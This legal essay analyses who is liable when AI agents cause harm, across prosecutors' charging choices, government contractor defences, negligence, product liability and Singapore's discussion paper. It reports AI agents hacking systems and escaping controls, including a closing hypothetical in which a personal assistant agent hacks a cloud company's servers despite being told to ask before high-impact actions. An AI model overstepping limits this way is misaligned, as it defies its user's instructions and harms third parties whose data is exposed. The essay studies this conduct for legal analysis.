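If the developer had warned the prime contractor about the form in writing, the prime contractor could no longer claim ignorance. This gives firms a reason not to ask for warnings. Courts partly address this by treating someone as knowing a fact if they thought it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. That rule would apply to a manager who told staff to stop forwarding alerts, but not to one who had never thought about alerts.

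In the invented case, the wrongful stops alone would probably not be a crime. Prosecutors would have a much stronger case if the subcontractor billed the agency for reviews it knew nobody had done, or deleted the log to obstruct an investigation. Fraud and obstruction laws already cover this conduct, and a person would have made the decision to lie or delete the log.

### The Uber test car in Arizona

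In the closest tested example, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* describes how the car detected her but neither stopped nor alerted its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Meyer (2019) reported that the car's automated braking had been switched off to reduce erratic behaviour and that Vasquez was supposed to intervene.

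Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been watching television on a phone. Her lawyers disputed this, saying she had been looking at a work messaging app while the show played on another phone. She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere" (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

The local Maricopa County prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Sullivan Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She did not explain why. She recommended that an expert work out what the driver could have seen, and returned the case to Maricopa County.

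In September 2020, Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023). The court left the offence undesignated, so a judge could later reduce it to a misdemeanour. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and ended its testing in Arizona.

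The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver's inattention was the main cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly and for failing to supervise drivers or counter their overreliance on the automation. The prosecutor's letter came eight months before those findings.

Since Polk gave no reasons, any explanation of why prosecutors did not charge Uber is a guess. Arizona, like many states, generally convicts a company of a serious crime only if its directors or senior managers took part in it or recklessly tolerated it. That standard is much harder to meet than the federal one. The evidence against the driver was also simpler. Prosecutors had a video of one person looking down, but to build a case against Uber they would have had to reconstruct months of decisions by engineers and managers.

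The driver bore some responsibility, since watching the road was her job. But the result resembles what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, because the only person convicted had no control over how Uber designed the system. Uber had developed the self-driving software, run the test and hired the driver, so prosecutors did not have to work out what each of several firms knew. They would have to do so in a case involving the benefits agent, and the easiest evidence to use would again be against an individual, the reviewer whose name appears beside each stopped payment.

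### When the evidence or the suspect is abroad

American prosecutors can order a company within reach of their courts to produce records that it controls, even if it stores them abroad. But if the subcontractor runs the benefits agent from another country and has no American business presence, it can ignore the order. Prosecutors would then have to ask its government for help under a treaty, which can be slow. A White House review group estimated in 2013 that the United States took an average of about ten months to answer such requests from other countries. A firm that keeps logs for only six months, the general minimum under the EU AI Act, could have deleted them by then unless someone had ordered it to preserve them.

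The agency would avoid most of this delay by keeping a copy of each day's log in storage it controls. A suspect abroad might still not face trial, because countries usually extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both places, and not every country treats reckless supervision of software as a crime. Some countries do not extradite their own citizens at all.

The EU AI Act deals with part of the problem by requiring foreign providers to appoint an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU that acts for them under a written mandate. Under Article 22, a provider outside the EU must do this before it puts a high-risk system on the EU market. The representative must:

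- check that the provider has prepared the required technical documentation;
- keep that documentation available to authorities for ten years;
- give authorities the information they request, including logs that the provider controls;
- end the mandate and tell the authorities if it believes the provider is breaking its duties under the Act.

This rule applies to benefits systems from December 2027. Article 54 already requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to have a representative, but it exempts some open-source models.

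A representative gives a regulator someone local to question but does not replace the provider as the defendant in a criminal trial. The Act relies mainly on administrative fines and leaves criminal law to the member states. The requirement to appoint a representative applies to the provider, not to a foreign subcontractor that only runs the system. If the subcontractor keeps the logs on its own servers and the provider has no right to them, the representative may have no logs to hand over.

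### Prosecutions and bills in 2025 and 2026

When a person deliberately uses an AI agent to break into a computer, existing law works reasonably well, because that person has the necessary intent. An executive order directs federal prosecutors to pursue such cases. It is unclear how the law applies to firms whose agents commit what would be crimes without anyone asking them to.

No prosecutor had charged OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by mid-October 2026, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress in September that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes. States have shown more interest. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its evidence, according to *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records in AI agent hacking* (Mack, 2026).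 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has widened an investigation of OpenAI to consider criminal charges, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026). But the lawsuit he filed in June is civil, as is the one California filed in November.

Several proposals would create new criminal penalties. In October 2025, Senator Josh Hawley and colleagues from both parties announced a bill to punish companies that let chatbots have sexually explicit conversations with children or encourage them to harm themselves. Uthmeier wants Florida to punish corporations whose chatbots engage in criminal activity (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*).

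The proposal most relevant to agents is a bill that Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced by October 1, 2026. It would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Its prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley's support for new AI regulation as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

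Covering both developers and operators makes it harder for each to blame the other, but any such law must also specify what state of mind prosecutors have to prove. If they must prove that a firm intended the hack, little will change. If they need not prove any fault, a careful operator could face conviction because of a flaw in a model it could not inspect. Recklessness, judged separately for each firm, is a better standard. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the question to owning a tiger and leaving its cage unlocked, where the owner does not intend the harm but knows it could happen. A developer would be liable for ignoring signs that its agents were escaping their controls, and an operator for ignoring an alert.

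The threat of prison would give firms more reason than civil penalties do to hide what their agents have done. Prosecutors could therefore treat prompt disclosure as a strong reason not to charge a firm, unless the firm had lied or destroyed evidence.

Prosecutors would still need records to show what each firm knew. A 2026 House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require companies to preserve forensic records, including the model's weights, after certain incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Investigators could then rerun the model under similar conditions and test a company's claim that nobody could have foreseen what the model did.

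## When a government contractor can be sued

Even a successful prosecution may leave the people harmed without compensation. A claimant who lost a home because the benefits agent stopped a payment could sue the contractors for negligence, which doesn't require a contract with them. But US government contractors have defences that other companies lack. The Supreme Court narrowed several of these defences in 2026.

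Contractors are attractive defendants partly because the government is immune unless Congress has consented to the lawsuit. In the Federal Tort Claims Act, Congress consented to many suits over federal employees' negligence, but it kept the immunity for decisions that involve official discretion and for the military's combatant activities in wartime. The Act does not cover contractors, who have spent decades asking judges for some of the same protection.

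### Doing what the government asked

The oldest defence comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). The government hired a company to build dikes to make the Missouri River easier to navigate. The work washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm, as expected. The Supreme Court held that the company owed the family nothing, because it had followed the government's instructions and the government had the legal power to give them. A contractor loses this protection if it exceeds its authority, or if the government had no power to grant that authority.

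Contractors have called the defence "derivative sovereign immunity", implying that they share the government's own immunity. The Supreme Court rejected that description in *GEO Group v. Menocal* on February 25, 2026. According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, GEO runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado. One of its policies required detainees to clean the common areas without pay, and those who refused faced up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. Another offered $1 a day for other jobs, such as laundry. Alejandro Menocal, who was held there in 2014, sued GEO on behalf of the detainees. GEO replied that its federal contract had directed it to adopt both policies. The trial judge read the contract and found that GEO had devised them itself.

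GEO wanted to appeal immediately. Defendants who claim an immunity can do so, because an immunity is a right not to stand trial. All nine justices agreed that *Yearsley* does not provide an immunity. Justice Elena Kagan explained that it protects contractors only when they have acted lawfully, which makes it an ordinary defence. A contractor that loses on *Yearsley* before trial must therefore go through the trial before it can appeal. This helps plaintiffs in settlement talks, because an early appeal can hold up a case for years, and Menocal's was already more than 11 years old.

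### Building what the government approved

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026) recounts the facts of *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward. The father argued that state law required a hatch that opened inward, but the government's contract required one that opened outward, so the manufacturer could not comply with both.

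When state and federal law conflict in this way, federal law displaces state law. Lawyers call this preemption, and it ends the claim. *Boyle* applies it to a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

- the government approved precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

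The last condition removes a supplier's reason to keep quiet about a risk. The defence generally doesn't cover an off-the-shelf product, or a defect that the specifications didn't address.

### The battlefield rule

In 2009 the D.C. Circuit went much further than *Boyle* in *Saleh v. Titan*, a suit by people who said contractors had taken part in abusing them at Abu Ghraib. The court held that federal law preempts state-law claims against a service contractor in wartime if the contractor is integrated into combatant activities and the military retains command authority. It based this rule on the Federal Tort Claims Act's exception for combatant activities, even though the Act does not apply to contractors. The court treated any application of state tort law to a battlefield as a conflict, whereas *Boyle* requires a judge to find a conflict between what the contract required and what state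 law required.

The rule could therefore protect a contractor that had disobeyed the military, which Judge Merrick Garland objected to in his dissent. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, South Carolina and three neighbouring states, adopted the rule in 2014. Former detainees had other suits in progress, and one settled in 2012, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Victory for Abu Ghraib Torture Survivors*.

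### Hencely v. Fluor

The Supreme Court considered the battlefield rule in a case about the 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber, Ahmad Nayeb, worked in a vehicle yard there. The Army required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible to support the Afghan economy and government. The Army interviewed and screened Nayeb, learned that he had once been involved with the Taliban, and approved him anyway. A subcontractor of the American company Fluor then hired him.

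Fluor's contract made it responsible for overseeing its subcontractors' workers as well as its own. Nayeb wore a red badge, which meant Fluor had to escort him everywhere on the base except at his work site and keep him in "constant view".

The Army investigated the bombing and found Fluor primarily responsible:

- Fluor's supervisors did not clearly understand who was supposed to supervise Nayeb.
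- Nayeb slept on the job and left his work area without a reason, either of which was a ground for dismissal, but Fluor did not discipline him adequately.
- He checked out tools that his job did not require and used them to build the bomb on the base.
- At the end of his shift, Fluor relied on a sign-out sheet run by another Afghan employee instead of escorting him to the exit.

On the day of the attack, Nayeb walked around the base for nearly an hour before anyone stopped him. He was heading towards a Veterans Day race when Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, tried to question him. Nayeb then detonated his explosive vest, killing five people and wounding 17. Hencely survived with a fractured skull and a permanent disability. The Army concluded that he had probably prevented a much greater tragedy.

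Hencely sued Fluor in South Carolina for negligence in supervising Nayeb, keeping him employed, and giving him tools. The lower courts dismissed the case under the battlefield rule. On April 22, 2026, the Supreme Court reinstated it by a vote of six to three.

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that no statute or constitutional provision blocked the suit, and that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct at issue. The Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but its rules required Fluor to supervise Nayeb. Thomas reasoned that even if the government's interest in running a war can displace state law, it could do so only when the plaintiff is really challenging the military's own conduct or decision. In 2008, the Defense Department had warned contractors not to expect to use the government's sovereignty to avoid accountability for their own actions.

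Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh. He argued that the Constitution gives the power to make war only to the federal government, so state law cannot regulate security on a base in a war zone. He did not defend the battlefield rule. Fluor has said it will blame the military, so a jury may end up judging the Army's decision to admit a former Taliban member. The parties may demand secret documents and question commanders under oath. Contractors may hesitate to follow a commander's orders if a jury could second-guess those orders years later. The trial court might also have to apply Afghan law, whose civil code covers compensation for harm in a sentence or two.

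Alito is probably right about how the trial will go. But Hencely's own claims are about escorts, discipline and tools, and the Fourth Circuit concluded that a court could decide them without judging whether military decisions were reasonable. If the Army's choices become the main subject, it will be because Fluor raised them. It would be odd to dismiss an injured soldier's suit because the defendant plans to blame someone else.

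Alito also pointed out an unfairness to contractors. If South Carolina law applies and a jury finds both Fluor and the Army at fault, Fluor may have to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages because he cannot sue the Army.

The decision allows Hencely to try to prove that Fluor was negligent, but does not establish that it was. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone* (2026) notes that the decision also overturned similar tests in the D.C. and Third Circuits. Congress could restore the protection by statute, as it has done for contractors that carried out atomic weapons tests.

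### Al Shimari v. CACI

Three former Abu Ghraib prisoners lost a verdict they had won against CACI around the time Hencely won the right to a trial. Suhail Al Shimari, Asa'ad Al-Zuba'e and Salah Al-Ejaili, who worked as a school principal, a fruit vendor and a journalist, had sued the company in 2008 over the abuse they suffered at the prison. They argued that CACI's interrogators had conspired with military police, who abused prisoners to "soften them up" for questioning. They did not allege that the interrogators had hurt them physically.

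The first trial, in April 2024, ended without a verdict. That November, a second jury found CACI liable for two conspiracies, one to torture prisoners and one to subject them to cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. The jury awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, or $42 million in total.

The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict on March 12, 2026, by two votes to one. The majority opinion, *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (Floyd, 2026), rejected CACI's argument that it should share the government's immunity. CACI had to show that the government authorised the specific conduct at issue. It was not enough that the Army had hired it for interrogation work. The battlefield rule was still in force but did not help CACI. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* explains that the rule displaced state law,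 while the men's remaining claims rested on federal law.

The federal law was the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim for a wrong "committed in violation of the law of nations" but doesn't specify what anyone can sue for. In 2004 the Supreme Court had allowed judges, in rare cases, to recognise a right to sue over violations of international rules as widely accepted and clearly defined as the ban on piracy was in the 18th century.

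On June 23, 2026, the Supreme Court ended this practice in *Cisco Systems v. Doe*. Practitioners of Falun Gong, a religious movement, had accused Cisco of building surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government find and persecute them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, held that courts may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law. She wrote that creating them is Congress's job and that such cases always risk interfering with foreign policy. At most, the statute still covers piracy, attacks on ambassadors' rights and violations of safe conduct (a government's promise of safe passage). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling shut out nearly everyone who might sue under the statute over a violation of international law.

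Barrett also reasoned that Congress had already provided an alternative in the Torture Victim Protection Act. But that law covers only torture under the authority of a foreign nation, so it gives no claim to people whom Americans tortured in an American-run prison.

The three men tried to save their verdict by arguing that CACI, like pirates, had pursued profit through cruelty, without any government's authority and beyond the reach of any foreign government. The Fourth Circuit had used the phrase "modern-day pirates" in March, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). CACI Premier Technology (2026) answered in a brief that resembling a pirate did not make it one, and that piracy happens on the high seas. The judges agreed that the claims could not proceed. On August 28, they withdrew their March opinion and ordered the trial court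 to dismiss the case (*Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*, 2026).

Al-Ejaili said afterwards that the most important part was that a jury had believed them (Center for Constitutional Rights, *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict*, 2026).

### Why the soldier could sue and the prisoners could not

To win a lawsuit, a plaintiff needs a cause of action, meaning a law that gives a right to sue, and the defendant must have no defence that defeats it. One of the two cases was decided on whether there was a cause of action, and the other on whether there was a defence.

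| | *Hencely* | *Al Shimari* |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | An American soldier | Three Iraqi former prisoners |
| Source of the right to sue | South Carolina negligence law | A right that judges had recognised under the Alien Tort Statute |
| What the Supreme Court decided | Federal law does not block the claim | In *Cisco*, that judges cannot create such a right |
| Result in 2026 | The suit goes ahead | The court dismissed the suit |

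The men lost to CACI because, after *Cisco*, their claims no longer had a legal basis. No court found that the government had authorised the abuse.

The plaintiffs also brought state-law claims but later dropped them. From 2014 until April 2026, the Fourth Circuit's battlefield rule would have been a serious obstacle to those claims. *Hencely* removed it six weeks after the March ruling, too late to help them. The dismissal leaves them free to file a new case on other grounds, but more than 20 years after the abuse, a court might well find that they waited too long.

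Other foreigners can still try suing under state law, which generally doesn't depend on the plaintiff's nationality. The plaintiffs in *Cisco* are arguing that a federal court can hear their state-law claims. But when the harm happened abroad, a court may apply the law of the country where it happened, and the plaintiff still has to find an American court with power over the case.

### Who authorises a step that the agent chose?

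None of these cases involved software that chooses its own steps. What follows applies them to AI agents by analogy, and a court could disagree.

In an example from *Boyle*, the government buys an air conditioner under a contract that specifies how much cooling it must provide but not how to build it. State law requires manufacturers to include a certain safety feature. The manufacturer can provide both the cooling and the safety feature, so there is no conflict, and somebody hurt because the feature was missing can sue. The manufacturer can't claim that the government authorised leaving the feature out, because the government never considered the matter.

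A contract for an AI agent usually resembles the one for the air conditioner. It states the goal, such as stopping payments to people who are not entitled to them, and leaves the method to the agent, which is much of what the client is paying for. If state law requires reasonable care, the contractor can comply without breaching the contract, for example by having a person confirm each decision to stop a payment. On this reading, nobody in the government authorised the agent's wrongful stops, and the contractor has to answer for them as part of its method.

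The contractor could reasonably reply that the agency knew it was buying software that would make its own decisions, and gave that software access to the payment system. If an official also signed a grant of authority to stop up to 100 payments a day, the contractor could argue that the agency had authorised every stop within that limit.

Nayeb's case suggests why this argument should usually fail. The Army vetted him and approved his presence on the base, but that approval did not authorise Fluor to leave him alone there. Similarly, an agency can approve an AI agent and give it permissions without approving careless supervision. In *Hencely*, the government also asked the Supreme Court to protect whatever a contractor does in combatant activities within the scope of its contract, but the majority refused.

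*Hencely* does not completely settle the matter, though, because the Court assumed that Fluor had broken the Army's instructions. A contractor whose client said nothing about method has not broken any instructions. The air-conditioner example does deal with silence, but it was only an illustration, and the Court did not have to decide such a case.

If this reasoning is right, the defence gets weaker as agents get more freedom. A contractor can cite the agency's own rules when it runs a simple program that applies them, but it has far fewer agency instructions to cite when its agent decides how to investigate each claimant.

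### Three versions of the benefits case

The benefits agency is not fighting a war, so its contractors could never have used the battlefield rule. They would rely on *Yearsley* and *Boyle*. If state negligence law would compensate the claimants for late fees and lost housing, and no benefits statute protects the contractors, the outcome depends largely on what the agency did before the agent stopped the 1,200 payments.

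Suppose first that the agency's contract required the prime contractor to stop every payment for which the employment record was more than 90 days old, and the agent followed that instruction exactly, cutting off 1,200 people who were still entitled to their money. This is close to the dikes in *Yearsley*, because the harm came from obeying the instruction. The defence would still fail if the agency had no power to give the instruction, for instance because benefits law required it to notify people before cutting them off. In an 1804 case that Thomas cites, a navy captain had to pay damages for seizing a ship on orders that exceeded the president's authority. The defence would also fail if the agent misread the dates, because the agent would not have done what the agency specified.

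In the second version, the prime contractor warned the agency in writing that the agent would misread one type of form and wrongly stop about ten payments a day, and the agency told it to go ahead. Under *Boyle*, the contractor has a decent argument, because an informed official weighed the risk and accepted it. But the agent wrongly stopped 400 payments a day, and the agency had accepted only about ten. The contractor would also need approval from someone authorised to give it, and a contracting officer's representative, who can't change the contract's terms, may not qualify.

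It is also unclear whether *Boyle* applies to agents. The case concerned the design of equipment, and the Defense Department told contractors in 2008 that it did not protect those providing services. An agent is partly a designed product and partly a service that somebody performs every day. A court might apply *Boyle* to a flaw in the model but not to a reviewer who ignored an alert.

In the third version, the case as first described, the agency knew nothing. It set a goal, and the contractors chose the model, the instructions and the staffing. None of the defences applies, so the claimants could try to prove negligence. Their claim would be stronger if the contract had required someone to answer alerts within an hour and the subcontractor had ignored one. That would closely resemble *Hencely*, where the contractor had failed to provide the supervision its contract required.

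For each version and possible cause of the fault, the table shows whether the contractors would have a good defence based on the government's authority.

| Cause of the wrongful stops | Agency specified the behaviour | Agency approved it after a warning | Agency knew nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misread a document | No, because the agent departed from the specification | Perhaps, for errors of the kind and number disclosed | No |
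| Careless instruction to the agent | Yes, if the agency dictated the instruction and had the power to | Perhaps, if the agency saw the instruction and understood the risk | No |
| Subcontractor ignored an alert | No, unless the agency ordered it to ignore such alerts | No, unless the agency had agreed to leave such alerts unanswered | No |

### What the defences reward

*Boyle* requires a supplier to warn the government only about dangers the supplier knew of, which works less well in a chain of contractors. If the developer knew that its model misread a certain form but never told the prime contractor, the prime contractor could say that it had disclosed everything it knew. A firm could benefit from not asking about dangers, as in a criminal case. A court could avoid this by expecting the prime contractor to ask, but *Boyle*'s test does not mention this duty.

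Contractors could also abuse the requirement by sending the agency 300 pages listing everything that might go wrong. A court should ask whether an official understood the particular risk and chose to accept it. A short warning signed by a named official is much better evidence of that than a long list in an appendix.

When one of these defences succeeds, the government does not necessarily pay in the contractor's place. The claimants could appeal to recover the stopped payments. But if they sued over an eviction, the government would probably argue that how to check benefits was a matter of official discretion, for which it is still immune from suit. People harmed by an agency's instruction can therefore have nobody to sue, even when the agency is known to have given it.

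Military agents would raise the same problem with higher stakes. If an officer ordered a strike on a building that software had wrongly identified as a target, the strike would be the military's own decision, and *Hencely* suggests that federal law may still protect that sort of conduct. A claim that the developer had hidden a known fault from the officer would be different, because the military never decided to accept that fault. But the victims' relatives would probably be foreigners, and since *Cisco* they could not use the Alien Tort Statute against the developer. They would have to rely on state law or the law of their own country, and get evidence from a classified system.

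An agency can at least avoid accidentally giving its contractors a defence by stating in the contract that approving a design, granting the agent access or receiving a general warning does not authorise careless operation. A court deciding what the government had authorised would have good reason to look at that clause first.

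## Dividing civil liability among developer, integrator and operator

Even when the benefits contractors have no defence based on the government's authority, the claimants must show that a particular firm owes them money. Without a contract, they must rely on duties that the law itself imposes. Each of these duties applies to only some firms in the chain, and several don't cover purely financial losses, which make up most of the claimants' losses.

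### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must prove that a firm owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable firm would have, and that its carelessness caused a foreseeable kind of loss. The claimant has to prove this separately against each firm.

The claimants would need evidence that the developer knew, or should have known, that its model misread certain documents, and that it neither fixed the fault nor warned anyone. They could point to a careless instruction or inadequate testing by the prime contractor. The case against the subcontractor is the simplest of the three if somebody there ignored an alert. If the records are missing, the claimants may not be able to prove any of this.

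Foreseeability is particularly difficult to judge when software chooses its own steps. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who thinks many AI errors may be unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works. But the legal test is generally whether a firm could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it came about. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's technology regulator, gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company that deployed the agent might not have foreseen theft, but it could have foreseen that its agent would lose people money. Similarly, the benefits contractors could foresee that their agent might stop payments wrongly, even if nobody expected it to misread a particular form.

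### What California's AB 316 changes

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to the developer, the integrator and the operator.

Under AB 316, a defendant can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can still show that somebody else was at fault, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The bill also doesn't remove the need to prove carelessness. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee discusses the bill alongside the state's existing rule that people are responsible for harm caused by their lack of ordinary care.

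The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes the law as "a simple but powerful guardrail". The law is simple, but it is most useful against a firm that has no other defense. A firm that can't argue that the agent acted by itself can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, and in many cases the two arguments will rest on the same evidence.

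AB 316 also doesn't specify how courts should divide the loss. Srinivasan points out that this becomes harder when one company's agent picks another company's agent during a task, because product law's rules for makers of component parts assume that a manufacturer chose the parts beforehand. She suggests that legislators choose between making every developer liable for the whole loss, dividing it by fault, or presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise.

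### Employees, contractors and duties that stay put

An employer is liable for harm that its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. If a reviewer at the subcontractor ignored the alert, the claimants can hold the subcontractor liable by proving only that the reviewer was careless on the job. This liability usually does not extend to the prime contractor, because a firm that hires an independent contractor is generally not responsible for the contractor's carelessness. The prime contractor may be liable if it kept control of the daily work or was careless in choosing the subcontractor.

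As in criminal law, software does not count as an employee, so this route fails if the AI agent malfunctions and no human was careless. Software is also not a legal "agent", meaning a person or firm that acts on another's behalf.

Some duties, which lawyers call non-delegable, stay with a party even if it hires someone else to perform them. Courts impose them for especially dangerous work, for example, and some statutes create others. A claimant must prove that the duty exists and that someone failed to perform it, but doesn't have to show that the party owing it was careless in hiring.

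In the invented case, the clearest duty of this kind belongs to the agency. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the government must offer people a hearing before it ends their welfare payments. An agency cannot avoid that obligation by giving the work to a contractor. But because the agency has immunity, the claimants would probably recover only their payments under this duty, not their other losses.

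### Mobley v. Workday

Discrimination law can apply more directly to a software vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday, which had never been his prospective employer.

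The main federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was its customers' agent. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) explains that an outside firm can be liable if an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. This applies even if the firm uses software to do it, as Workday allegedly did, but the software must take part in the decision rather than merely apply the employer's own criteria by rote.

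Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical. A vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers don't know it does this. They haven't discriminated intentionally, so if the law doesn't cover the vendor either, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. This is a convincing reason to hold the vendor responsible, and it applies to any chain in which one firm knows what the tool does and another formally makes the decision.

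The 2024 order let the case continue but did not find that Workday had discriminated. Workday denies it and says its technology considers only job qualifications. Since then:

- In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.
- In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.
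- In June 2026 Lin let claims under California law proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).
- In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.
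- On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to break up the age collective and to reject broader class claims. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

Workday's latest filings show how a vendor can use the contracting chain in its defence. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says two companies built the three disputed features and each customer chooses whether to switch them on. It also says applicants reported the same results from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and nearly 500 that had not.

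The last point is serious, since software can't have rejected applicants it never scored. But a rejected applicant sees only the rejection, while Workday and its customers know which features were on. The privilege ruling makes it even harder for applicants to find out what happened, because it gives vendors a reason to have their lawyers direct any tests that might produce embarrassing results.

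An employer can still be liable when a claimant sues the vendor. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, notes that employers remain responsible for checking the tools they buy. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, employers in Connecticut have not been able to use reliance on AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026.

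*Mobley* would help the benefits claimants only if the wrongful stops disproportionately affected a group that discrimination law protects, and if that law covered an agency's contractors as well as the agency.

### Defective products

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. American courts have long applied it to physical goods, but they disagree about whether software is a product.

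The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lists software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026 (a May 2026 correction changed the date from December 9). Open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially is exempt.

A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court considers, among other things, how any ability to keep learning affects the product.

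The directive eases the claimant's burden of proof in two ways. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link, or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption.

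In a European version of the invented case, the prime contractor would count as the manufacturer of the agent, and the developer as the manufacturer of a component, the model. Both could be liable. The developer would have a defence if the defect came from the agent's design or from the prime contractor's instructions. Either firm could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence could matter for AI models, whose faults are often hard to find before people use them.

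The subcontractor would probably not be liable under the directive, because running a product does not make a firm its manufacturer. It might be liable if it had substantially modified the agent. Its carelessness would not reduce what the others owed. Even if that carelessness and a defect together caused the harm, the manufacturer would owe the injured person full compensation and could not limit that liability by contract. When several firms are liable under the directive, the injured person can claim the whole amount from any of them.

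The firms can still divide the cost among themselves, with one exception for small suppliers. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree in advance not to recover its losses from that company. This protects the small company, but the manufacturer then has to pay for that company's mistakes.

The product directive leaves negligence claims to national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, partly by letting courts presume a link between a firm's fault and what its AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters most to people with purely financial losses, because the product directive does not help them.

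### Singapore's hypothetical case

The IMDA paper tests negligence and strict liability (liability without fault) on a single set of facts. It came from a working group of more than 20 people, mostly lawyers and academics but also staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The group made no specific policy recommendations.

Alice uses a personal assistant agent made by Company Y. She gives it access to a document that contains her credit card details and is stored by a cloud company, Z. She also tells it to ask her before taking any high-impact action. Later, she tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document. The attack further disrupts Z's service and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers have their identities stolen.

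The agent's written reasoning shows that it recognised the hack as a high-impact action. It went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might fill up. Y had warned in its terms of use that the agent might do unexpected things and that users were responsible for them.

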